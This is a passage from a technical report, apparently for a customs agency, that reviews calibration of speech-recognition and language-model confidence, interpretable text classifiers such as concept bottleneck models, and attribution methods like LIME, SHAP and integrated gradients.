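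| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

Before the correction, more than a fifth of all tokens in the worst noise were wrong but had high confidence. The correction more than halved that share. But at −5 to 0 dB it doubled the calibration error, probably because it lowered scores that had been about right. The artificial noise also doesn't imitate the accents, poor handsets and changing background sounds of real calls.

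The same weakness appears outside speech. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image classifiers with T chosen on clear images. With heavy cloud added to the images, one model had an ECE of 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it.

Li and colleagues trained their second network on audiobooks, then tested it on recorded talks and telephone calls. They scored how well it identified fully correct utterances, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The network raised the score from 34 to 71 for recorded talks, which are fairly similar to audiobooks, but only from 35 to 52 for telephone calls. The telephone score rose to 61 when they also trained the network on untranscribed telephone calls and gave it a language model built from telephone conversations.

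The customs agency should therefore measure calibration on its own calls, which takes little audio. A thousand words is about seven minutes of speech, and if the system transcribes 88% of them correctly, the margin of error is about two percentage points. The words should come from many calls, because errors cluster in bad recordings.

### Confidence that language models put into words

Large language models can now transcribe, translate and classify, and a user can ask one how sure it is. Its reply is often the only confidence figure available, since many companies don't give customers the probabilities behind their models' answers. But a reply such as "95% confident" is generated text, so it may differ from those probabilities.

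ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *ConfidenceBench*, using 200 multiple-choice questions and asking for a confidence with each answer. Some questions were almost impossible to know the answer to, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result:

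Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated confidence, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875.

Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models at the time. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, but one person's score is weak evidence of how people compare with machines. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can improve its score just by answering more questions correctly.

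Newer models still differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In the tests for *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

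The confidence that small models state can be almost useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their output probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better.

Some models' internal activity indicates their accuracy better than the confidence they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match that signal reduced the calibration error. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components, and intervening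 on these also improved calibration. Both methods need access to a model's internals, which an agency that rents a commercial model doesn't usually have. The agency can still check the model's stated confidence against its accuracy on the agency's own recordings.

### ConFides, a transcript viewer for intelligence analysts

*ConFides* (2024) describes a transcript viewer that its developers designed with US Defense Department analysts during 2023. The viewer shows transcripts and confidence scores from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in three linked views, below an audio player and a search bar.

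- The confidence overview draws each line of the transcript as a rectangle. Its width shows the length of the line, and its opacity shows the average confidence.
- The word tree shows which words most often come before or after a search term.
- The transcript view underlines each word, with an opacity that depends on its confidence, and lets the analyst correct the text.

The paper demonstrates the viewer on the Nixon tapes, recordings that President Richard Nixon secretly made of his conversations. The word "pandas" has a confidence of only 52%, in a line that averages 80%. An analyst who looked only at the overview could easily miss it, since an average can hide a doubtful word. A customs line with 19 words at 98% and a date at 50% would still average almost 96%.

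Later in the demonstration, the analyst accepts a date without listening to it because its confidence score is 100%. That would be reasonable if a test had shown that words with this score are almost always right. Tests by Kuhn and colleagues give some reason for caution, since Amazon's recogniser had an average confidence of 0.98 but a word error rate of 8%. Some of those errors were missing words, which have no score, so these figures slightly overstate its overconfidence.

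The transcript also contains four cities, with confidences of 93 to 100%, that don't answer the analyst's question. The scores only reflect the recogniser's confidence that it heard the names correctly, so she has to read the surrounding conversation to find out whether a name answers her question.

AWS doesn't disclose how it computes the scores, so analysts can't tell whether the scores come from softmax or a separate network, or whether an update has changed their meaning. Analysts could still check the scores' calibration against a human transcript, but they would need to repeat the check after each update.

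The paper reports no user study and leaves one to future work. Because working analysts were involved, the viewer is more likely to suit their tasks, but it is unknown whether they find more errors with it than with a plain transcript.

### Whether marking doubtful words helps

Experiments with other tools have mostly been disappointing. Vertanen and Kristensson had 16 people dictate short paragraphs and then click on the recogniser's mistakes. In half the trials, the software underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger colour for lower confidence. Participants found 84% of errors with the underlining and 81% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also no faster with the underlining.

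That overall result combined two opposite effects. Participants found 92% of the errors that the software had visibly underlined, compared with 81% of similar errors in plain text. For errors without visible underlining, the rate fell from 82% to 71%. The fall was not statistically significant, but it would make sense if people stopped checking words that looked safe. Participants also knew what they had just dictated, which made errors easier for them to spot than they would be for the customs investigator.

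Recognisers have improved greatly since 2008, but their confidence scores still don't locate errors well. Kuhn and colleagues marked every word below a confidence threshold as a likely error. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody could know in advance, only 41 to 55% of the marked words were wrong, depending on the recogniser. The marks covered 36 to 64% of the wrong words. At the rates for Amazon's recogniser, a transcript with 80 wrong words would have about 86 marks, with about 45 on real errors and 41 on correct words. The other 35 errors would be unmarked.

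They then asked 36 German speakers to correct German transcripts while listening to the recordings. The participants removed 47% of the errors when the transcripts had no marks, 48% when they had a moderate number and 45% when they had many. Ten of the 16 who commented on the marks found them irritating. The participants had to work in real time and could not replay the audio. Marks might help an analyst most when she can replay it, by showing her which passages to hear again.

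Professional translators benefited a little more. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 of them, and 24 did the main task of correcting machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked with plain text, while others had highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty, on a separate model trained to find errors, or on changes that several other translators agreed were needed.

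No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster. Individual speed and the type of text mattered more. Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch translators with highlights changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may contribute, but there were only three translators for each language and type of highlight, so individual habits could also be responsible.

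The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of these than translators without. This is the most encouraging result for the customs investigator, whose misheard date is a similar kind of error. Highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered every planted error in both languages, but 13 errors are too few to show that they would do so reliably.

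Most of the translators did not notice the benefit. They said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several complained that the marks were distracting or often wrong. Even the highlights based on other translators' work were not generally popular, so more accurate marking may not be enough.

Sarti and colleagues propose combining highlights with suggested corrections, so the user can see why a word is in doubt. In the customs call, the screen could show "nineteenth (0.51) or twelfth (0.42)" beside a button that plays those two seconds of audio. The investigator could then ask a linguist to settle that one word.

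## Models that can be read directly, and what they cost in accuracy

An agency does not need separate explanations if its classifier is interpretable by design. The simplest such classifier for text is logistic regression on words, which adds up the words' weights and turns the total into a probability.

Suppose such a classifier scores messages for smuggling, starting from a fixed value, the bias, of −3.0. One message contains "shipment" (weight 1.8), "cash" (1.5) and "Friday" (0.2), and its other words have weights of zero. The total z and the probability p are:

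z = −3.0 + 1.8 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.5

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) = 0.62

The investigator can see how much "cash" mattered without a second program, by subtracting its 1.5 from z and recalculating the probability p. Without "cash", z would be −1.0 and p would be 0.27. This explanation can't be unfaithful, because it is the calculation that produced the score. It can still reveal a bad reason for the score: if "hear" had a weight of 2.0, she would suspect that the classifier had learned the greeting "Can you hear me?".

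The same weights explain the classifier as a whole. A weight of 1.5 multiplies the odds of smuggling by about 4.5 in every message that mentions cash.

A real classifier of this kind may have 20,000 weights, which makes it much harder to read. A three-minute call might contain 200 different words, most with small weights, so no short list accounts for the score. Words that occur together cause a worse problem. In freight calls, "bill" and "lading" nearly always appear together, because a bill of lading is a shipping document. When both words appear, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same score as weights of 1.6 and −0.6, and small chance differences in the training data can determine which pair the classifier learns. With the second pair, the investigator might conclude that "lading" is a sign of innocence.

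Developers can add a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. This shortens the list of words, but which of two related words stays on it may be random. The classifier also ignores context, so "no cash" adds the same 1.5 as "cash".

Classifiers that count words can be much less accurate than other models when labelled examples are scarce. In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) tested Naive Bayes, another word-counting classifier, using about 250 training examples for most tasks. Across six tasks other than sentiment, it averaged 49% correct, against 82% for a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the task. GPT-3.5 had the advantage of earlier training on English text, but an agency with only 250 labelled calls would face the same choice.

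### Rules that people can edit

A rule list replaces weights with conditions, and the first condition that fits decides the label:

1. If the call mentions a container and a seal, label it "smuggling arrangements".
2. Otherwise, if it mentions cash and a delivery date, label it "smuggling arrangements".
3. Otherwise, label it "other".

The investigator can say exactly which rule put a call on her list. In the customs call, "seal" was mistranslated as "filling", so the first rule does not match the call, but the second still does.

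Experts can write such rules themselves, though doing so for every text would be slow. In *Transforming Unstructured Text into Data with Context Rule Assisted Machine Learning (CRAML)*, Meisenbacher and Norlander (2023) had experts write rules about keywords and the words around them, then used the rules to label a large set of documents as training data for a classifier. With this method, they found thousands more suspected "no-poach" clauses, which stop franchise businesses from hiring each other's staff, than earlier research had. Anyone can trace the training labels back to the rules, but the trained classifier may still be opaque.

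*HEIDL* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network to generate the rules and has people choose among them. The software works out who does what to whom in each sentence. A rule then combines simple tests, such as whether the verb is on a list with "notify" and "transmit". The network learns which combinations are useful and gives each a weight. Users see each rule's precision, recall and some matching sentences, and can approve, reject or edit it. The final classifier drops the weights and gives a sentence the label if any approved rule fits.

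Four IBM data scientists used HEIDL to find contract sentences about communication between the two parties. The network had learned 188 rules from about 28,000 sentences in IBM's own contracts, and each person spent roughly half an hour reducing them to between five and eight. Yang and colleagues then tested the results on contracts from outside IBM. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are:

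F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Classifier | F1 on contracts from outside IBM |
|---|---|
| All 188 rules, with weights | 0.67 |
| Four people's rules combined | 0.55 |
| Opaque neural network | 0.44 |
| Best-scoring rules, without weights or editing | 0.41 |
| One person's rules, on average | 0.32 |

The combined rules beat the opaque network, as Yang and colleagues emphasise, but the 188 weighted rules did better still, so the step that made the model easy to read also made it less accurate. The average person's rules did worse than the opaque network, even though each person's rules had reached at least 75% precision and recall on IBM's contracts. A short list of sensible rules can therefore fit its training data too closely, just as a neural network can. One participant's rules made the others' unnecessary, so an agency might gain more from finding the right editor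 than from recruiting several, though this is only a hint because the study covered four people and one label.

### Scores for familiar categories

Another way to shorten a list of 20,000 weights is to group the words into categories. A lexicon is a list of words sorted under headings such as "money" or "family". Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which social scientists often use, has 6,548 words in 85 categories. A classifier can count the words in each category and give each category a weight. But word counts don't distinguish "bright" meaning shining from "bright" meaning intelligent.

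Lin and Morency (2023), in *SENTECON*, keep the categories but measure them with a language model. The method, SenteCon, has four steps:

1. The language model turns each word in a category into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The software averages these embeddings to get one point for the whole category.
3. It embeds a new sentence and measures how close it is to each category's point. "He wants half up front" could score highly for "money" without containing a word from that list.
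4. A linear layer, which weights and adds inputs as logistic regression does, turns the category scores into a prediction.

A variant called SenteCon+ builds the categories from whole sentences in the kind of text it will later classify. With the LIWC categories, it labelled 86.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 76.7% for counting words and 89.2% for an opaque classifier built on the same language model. When Lin and Morency fine-tuned the language model on the reviews, SenteCon+ reached 95.0% and the opaque classifier 95.1%.

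Lin and Morency also checked whether the category scores meant what their names suggested. People rated 100 lines from the television series *Friends* on 52 LIWC categories, with six raters for each. Before fine-tuning, SenteCon's scores agreed with the raters better than word counts did, but after fine-tuning on dialogue from the series, they agreed less well than word counts. The fine-tuned model may have been using the "money" score partly to encode other information that helped it predict. Lin and Morency advise using the version without fine-tuning where agreement with people matters, though it is about nine points less accurate on the film reviews.

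### Selecting a passage first

A classifier can also be easier to check if it predicts from less text. In a select-then-predict model, one network selects a passage and a second predicts the label from that passage alone. Ludan and colleagues describe the ideal passage, or rationale, as just enough text to support the prediction. From the customs call, the first network might pass on only "half now and half afterwards, in cash". The investigator would then know that the second network never received the greeting.

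An investigator who reads the chosen passage still wouldn't know why the first network picked it, or how the second got from the passage to the label. Developers rarely have examples of the right passages, so they usually train the two networks together, which means the networks can develop a private code. For instance, the first might pick passages with a comma from smuggling calls and passages without one from other calls. The second could then give the right label by checking for a comma, while the investigator assumed that the word "cash" had decided the label.

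This design also explains only one decision at a time. To find out how the model classifies calls in general, an analyst would have to read many selected passages and look for patterns.

### Deciding through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores a text on properties with human names, then predicts the label from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for images, with experts choosing the concepts. For the customs call, it might work like this:

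| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in cash | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Goods removed before delivery | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Tampering with a customs seal | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Bias | | | −2.0 |
| Total | | | 0.9 |

The total of 0.9 gives a probability of 0.71. The seal concept scores 0 because the English text mentions a filling instead. Once a linguist corrects the translation, the investigator can change that score to 1, which raises the probability to 0.96. She doesn't need to rerun the earlier stages or know how the network processes text.

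Ludan and colleagues' Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 both to find concepts and to score them. The software gives GPT-4 some texts that the current classifier gets wrong and asks for a concept that would tell them apart. Suppose two restaurant reviewers both praise the food and atmosphere, but one gives three stars and the other five. GPT-4 might suggest "menu variety" because the first reviewer complained about the limited choice. The software keeps the concept if it improves predictions on a sample of the training data. For each concept, GPT-4 then answers a question about every text with a score of −1, 0 or +1, and quotes the words that support its answer. A linear layer combines the scores from at most 30 concepts.

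This design breaks the decision into smaller judgements that a person can check, but GPT-4, which makes those judgements, is itself opaque. GPT-4's answers matched people's 82% of the time on average for restaurant reviews, but only 57% in a fake-news test. For one fake-news concept, which was about fact-checking, GPT-4's output claimed that it could check a text without access to any other source.

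Reading the concepts can also expose a fault in the data. In one test, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, but several of the concepts it used concerned only one of the two sentences. Researchers already knew this dataset allowed such shortcuts, though an analyst could have discovered them from the list of concepts.

Asking GPT-4 up to 30 questions about every text in a large collection is expensive. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) uses ChatGPT only to list concepts for each label. A cheaper embedding model then scores how similar each training text is to each concept. A network learns to reproduce these scores, and a linear layer turns its output into a label.

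On news topics, this classifier was right 90.1% of the time, while an opaque one was right 95.1% of the time. Sun and colleagues then corrected the training scores by setting a concept's score to zero if it belongs to a different label from the text's true label. With this correction, the classifier's accuracy rose to 94.5%.

The correction removes some of the embedding model's mistakes, but it also changes what the concepts mean. If "payment in cash" is on the list for smuggling, its training score is zero for every ordinary freight call, even one in which the callers discuss cash at length. The network therefore learns something closer to "payment in cash in a call about smuggling". Sun and colleagues asked people whether each concept fitted the texts that scored highest on it, but that test would miss this problem because those texts would be smuggling calls that did mention cash.

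### How information leaks past the names

Leakage means that concept scores carry information their names don't suggest. It often happens when the scores are probabilities (soft scores) instead of yes-or-no answers (hard scores).

Suppose a classifier predicts smuggling from one soft concept, "payment in cash", with a weight of 10 and a bias of −8.5. Two calls both mention cash, but one opens with "Can you hear me?" and gets a concept score of 0.95, while the other gets 0.75. Both scores would round to yes, but the linear layer gives the first call a smuggling probability of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The greeting therefore changes the label, although the investigator's screen shows only the cash concept.

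*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the hard answers and ĉ the soft scores, and H measures uncertainty. The formula measures how much the soft scores reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the hard answers. If the result is zero, the soft scores add no information about the label beyond what the hard answers give.

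Leakage can occur even when the concepts are unrelated to the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that soft scores for irrelevant concepts helped predict the label, and that leakage grew with the number of random concepts. In an example from *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), leakage occurred even with empty concepts. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model bases its predictions on its named concepts.

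An agency can test for this kind of leakage by replacing the soft scores with hard ones and measuring how much accuracy falls. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues propose a more general measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), but they tested it mainly on synthetic data.

Hard scores discard real differences of degree, and they can't make up for a missing concept. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues address the second problem by adding concepts one at a time until the set is complete. A hard-scored concept can also simply restate the label. An investigator who asks why a call was labelled as smuggling isn't helped by learning that it scored 1 for "discusses smuggling". Ludan and colleagues, who use hard scores, judged that about 15% of their own concepts did the whole task directly.

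### Switching off faulty features

People can sometimes correct an opaque classifier after training without making all of it readable. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, did this with small neural networks that turn each text into 30 numbers, or features, and then combine the features in a final layer. A feature has no name, so their software collects the training phrases that activate it most and displays them as a word cloud. People look at the cloud and say which label, if any, it supports. If their answer differs from the way the network uses the feature, the software switches it off:

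p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f holds the 30 features, W their weights for each label, and b the biases. Q starts as a table of ones, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by the matching number in Q. Setting a feature's column in Q to zero removes the feature's influence. The software then retrains the remaining weights in the final layer.

In one experiment, the networks had learned to tell Christian from atheist posts in online newsgroups. Many of the word clouds for atheism contained the names of people who posted often, such as Keith and Gregg. Based on crowd workers' answers, the software switched off about 14 of the 30 features. Macro F1, the average of each label's F1 score, then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on new posts from the same newsgroups, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion from elsewhere.

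The second result matters more for the customs agency. With the features that respond to one wiretap's names and greetings switched off, the classifier would score lower on calls from that wiretap but would probably do better on the next case.

The method depends on people's judgement. The researchers also tried to reduce gender bias in networks that distinguish surgeons from nurses and in others that detect abusive posts. Crowd workers chose which features to switch off, and their choices reduced the bias for surgeons and nurses but increased it for abusive posts. Many features in the abuse detectors responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers left them on. One annotator then switched off every feature that involved gendered words, which improved most of the bias measures but lowered F1 by up to four points.

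FIND would also take much more work on larger models. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, has 768 features before its final layer, and one feature may respond to several unrelated patterns, some useful and some harmful.

### The dispute over the trade-off

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started a four-year programme on explainable AI in 2017. One of its two test areas covered analysts who have to decide which of a program's recommendations to pursue. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe an apparent tension between performance and explainability. Their graph places neural networks at the end with high performance and low explainability, and decision trees, close relatives of rule lists, at the end with low performance and high explainability.

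They call the graph "notional", so it illustrates an idea, not measurements. The programme aimed to avoid the trade-off. It pursued neural networks that learn explainable features, models that are readable from the start, and methods that build a readable approximation of an opaque model.

Rudin (2018; journal version 2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to that last approach, arguing that explaining opaque models is likely to prolong bad practice and could do serious harm. She wants developers to build models that are interpretable from the start, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model. It criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build a readable model.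 If that is right, opaque models often come out ahead because nobody has seriously tried to build a readable alternative.

A readable model is more constrained than an opaque one, so with enough data of the right kind, the opaque model should do at least as well. But the constraints can help when the data are scarce or unrepresentative, as they did when people edited HEIDL's rules or switched off FIND's features. Rudin's advice may also be easier to follow for some inputs than for others. A person's age or number of past convictions means something on its own, but the meaning of "filling" depends on the words around it.

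### What readable models lose on the same texts

The newest results here come from *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026). Its model learns its own concepts during training, and another language model names them afterwards from the phrases that activate them. All the readable models in the table are concept bottlenecks. Each figure for an opaque model is the best in the same set of tests. Scores are accuracy unless marked otherwise.

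| Task | Study | Readable | Opaque | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Ranjbar and colleagues, 2026 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.4 |
| Toxic comments (F1) | Ranjbar and colleagues, 2026 | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.8 |
| Emotions (macro F1) | Ranjbar and colleagues, 2026 | 0.459 | 0.523 | 6.4 |
| Film reviews, corrected concepts | Sun and colleagues, 2024 | 0.941 | 0.946 | 0.6 |
| Film reviews, uncorrected concepts | Sun and colleagues, 2024 | 0.901 | 0.946 | 4.5 |
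| Product reviews | Ludan and colleagues, 2023 | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.8 |
| News topics | Ludan and colleagues, 2023 | 0.860 | 0.912 | 5.2 |
| Patent subjects | Ludan and colleagues, 2023 | 0.464 | 0.604 | 14.0 |
| Fake news | Ludan and colleagues, 2023 | 0.755 | 0.950 | 19.5 |

Ludan and colleagues used only about 250 test texts for most tasks, so their gap of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance, but the gaps for patents and fake news are too large to be explained that way. The opaque models are also fairly old. Newer language models would probably raise accuracy in both columns, because a concept bottleneck can also use them to score its concepts.

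The accuracy gap is small when separate clues add up to the answer and large when the clues depend on one another. A linear layer can classify a product review as positive by adding up its praise for the quality, the price and the delivery. But Ludan and colleagues point out that whether a claim in a news story is true can depend on when someone made it, and adding separate scores for the claim and the date can't express this. The investigator's task has some of the same difficulty, since cash and a container are each innocent in most freight calls but may be suspicious together.

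Rare labels are another weak point. Ranjbar and colleagues found that their model lost accuracy on emotions mostly in the labels with few examples. They cut the overall gap from 6.4 points to 1.4 by freezing an opaque model that had already learned the task and training only the concept layer. If only one in 500 of an agency's calls is useful, a small average gap could hide a large loss on the only label it cares about.

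Several of the smallest accuracy gaps also come from the models whose concept names are least certain to be right. Sun and colleagues closed most of their gap by using the true label to adjust the concept scores, and SenteCon matched the opaque model it was compared with only after its categories had drifted away from people's ratings. Ranjbar and colleagues' concepts had no names during training. Switching off the ten concepts that most supported an emotion label lowered its probability by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.001 for ten random concepts. This shows that the model relies on the concepts, but it could rely on them just as heavily if their names were wrong.

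Sentiment classification is the main task on which readable models lose little accuracy. Text Bottleneck Models came close to the best opaque models on it, using hard scores and concepts named in advance. On other tasks, an agency that wants concept names it can take literally should expect to lose some accuracy, and should measure how much on its own rare cases.

All these figures are for text, though some of it began as speech. On dialogue from *Friends*, Lin and Morency's fine-tuned model identified emotions with 59.9% accuracy, against 59.8% for the opaque model. Without fine-tuning, the figures were 54.6% and 58.9%, respectively. The dialogue is scripted, so these results are a poor guide to accuracy on intercepted calls, whose transcripts are full of recognition errors.

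Reyes (2026), in *AI Explainability in Classifying Political Speeches and Interviews*, also worked from text. He found that readable features such as the frequency of personal pronouns and interjections helped distinguish speeches from interviews. None of these studies compares readable and opaque classifiers that work on audio, using frequencies and loudness instead of words, so the accuracy gaps in the table don't show how much accuracy a readable model would lose on audio.

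## Explaining a text classifier's decision after the fact

An agency may keep an opaque classifier because the readable ones miss too many smuggling calls. It then needs a separate method to explain the scores. Most such methods produce attributions, usually by perturbation, in which the software alters part of the text, runs the classifier again and records the change in score. The same methods work on sound, with short stretches of audio in place of words.

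Suppose an opaque classifier gives the message "Shipment Friday" a smuggling score of 0.75. With only two words, the software can try every combination.

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| "Friday" only | 0.15 |
| "Shipment" only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.75 |

Together, "shipment" and "Friday" raise the classifier's score by 0.65. Alone, "shipment" adds 0.30 and "Friday" adds 0.05. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both words are present. Attribution methods differ in the scores they give each word because they treat that 0.30 differently.

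### Removing one word at a time

The simplest attribution for a word is the amount the score falls without it:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here f is the classifier's score and x is the full text. "Shipment" gets 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60, and "Friday" gets 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. These add up to 0.95, more than the total change of 0.65, because the method counts the shared 0.30 twice. Each number still correctly measures the effect of removing that one word and keeping the rest.

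Removal needs only 201 runs of the classifier for a text with 200 different words, one for the full text and one for each word. But it assumes that words act separately, and it fails badly when either of two words can have the same effect on the score. Suppose either "cash" or "money" is enough to raise a score from 0.10 to 0.80, and a call contains both. Removing either one leaves the score at 0.80, so both words get an attribution of zero. People repeat themselves on the phone, so an investigator could see a high score with almost nothing highlighted.

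### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed removing many words at once, in random combinations. Their method, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), fits a small readable model to the opaque classifier's behaviour around one text. It needs only the classifier's scores, so it works with any classifier. For text, it has five steps:

1. Make many variants of the text by deleting random sets of words.
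2. Run the classifier on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer it is to the original text.
4. Choose a limited number of words, such as ten, that best account for the scores.
5. Fit a linear model to those words and show its weights as the explanation.

The linear model g is the one that minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

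where z is a variant, D is its distance from the original text x, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance.

For "Shipment Friday", suppose each missing word halves a variant's weight. The full message has a weight of 1, the one-word variants 0.5 each, and the empty one 0.25. The best linear fit gives "shipment" 0.50 and "Friday" 0.25. If each missing word instead cut the weight tenfold, the fit would give 0.57 and 0.32, close to the results from removing one word. Nobody can say which setting is right, because σ is a choice rather than something the software measures.

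Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier trained to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. This is the "Can you hear me?" problem in real data, and explaining one post was enough to make a reader suspect it.

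LIME assumes that a linear model fits well near the text being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when it doesn't, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model matches the classifier on the variants and showing users the result. An explanation made of present and absent words also can't express word order, so it can't distinguish "the agent paid the driver" from "the driver paid the agent".

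Running time depends almost entirely on the classifier's speed. With 5,000 variants and a fairly light classifier, an explanation took under three seconds on a laptop. If the customs classifier needed a tenth of a second per text, 5,000 variants would take more than eight minutes, and explaining the investigator's top fifty calls would take about seven hours.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For text, the players are words and the payoff is the change in score. The software adds the words in every possible order, records how much the score rises when each word arrives, and averages the rises:

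φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, and n is the number of words. The factorials count how many orders put exactly the words in S before word i.

"Shipment" adds 0.30 when it comes first (0.40 − 0.10) and 0.60 when it comes after "Friday" (0.75 − 0.15), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. "Friday" adds 0.05 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes after "shipment", so its value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.65, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.75. Each value is the word's effect on its own plus half of the extra 0.30 that appears only when both words are present.

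In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought this idea together with LIME and other methods under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They prove that, among explanations that simply add up a number for each feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the attributions and the starting score add up to the classifier's output.
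- **Missingness:** a feature absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if a classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, the word's attribution doesn't fall.

LIME's usual settings break local accuracy or consistency. In the example with halved weights, the linear model predicts 0.72 for the full message instead of 0.75.

Exact Shapley values are out of reach for most texts because the number of word combinations doubles with each extra word. Twenty words already have more than a million combinations. The approximation in general use, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to a sample of variants much as LIME does, but replaces LIME's distance weight with one that leads to Shapley values:

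π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

Here k is the number of words the variant keeps, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. In a ten-word text, a variant that keeps one or nine words has 70 times the weight of a variant that keeps five. LIME gives a one-word variant very little weight because it is far from the original.

The mathematics does not define what it means for a word to be absent. When a word is absent, Lundberg and Lee use the classifier's average output given only the remaining words, but to calculate this quickly they treat words as independent. In freight documents, "bill" and "lading" are strongly correlated, so the software will use scores for many texts that contain one word but not the other, although the classifier may have seen almost no such texts in training.

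Shapley values from many texts can also show whether a classifier treats groups of people differently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes training a second classifier to guess a person's group from the Shapley values alone. If it does better than chance, the original model reaches its decisions differently across groups, even if each group gets the same share of positive decisions. A customs agency could use this to check whether its classifier relies on different words for speakers of two dialects.

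### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients works without deleting words, but it requires access to the network's internals. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an input changes slightly. The software calculates gradients for the words' embeddings, which are the numeric vectors that represent them.

The gradient at the actual input can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as an input x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, though x is the only reason the score isn't 0. Their solution is to start from a neutral baseline, move to the actual input in a straight line and add up the gradients along the way:

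IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, x the input, x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the distance covered from the baseline to the input. For text, the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros. The attributions always add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score.

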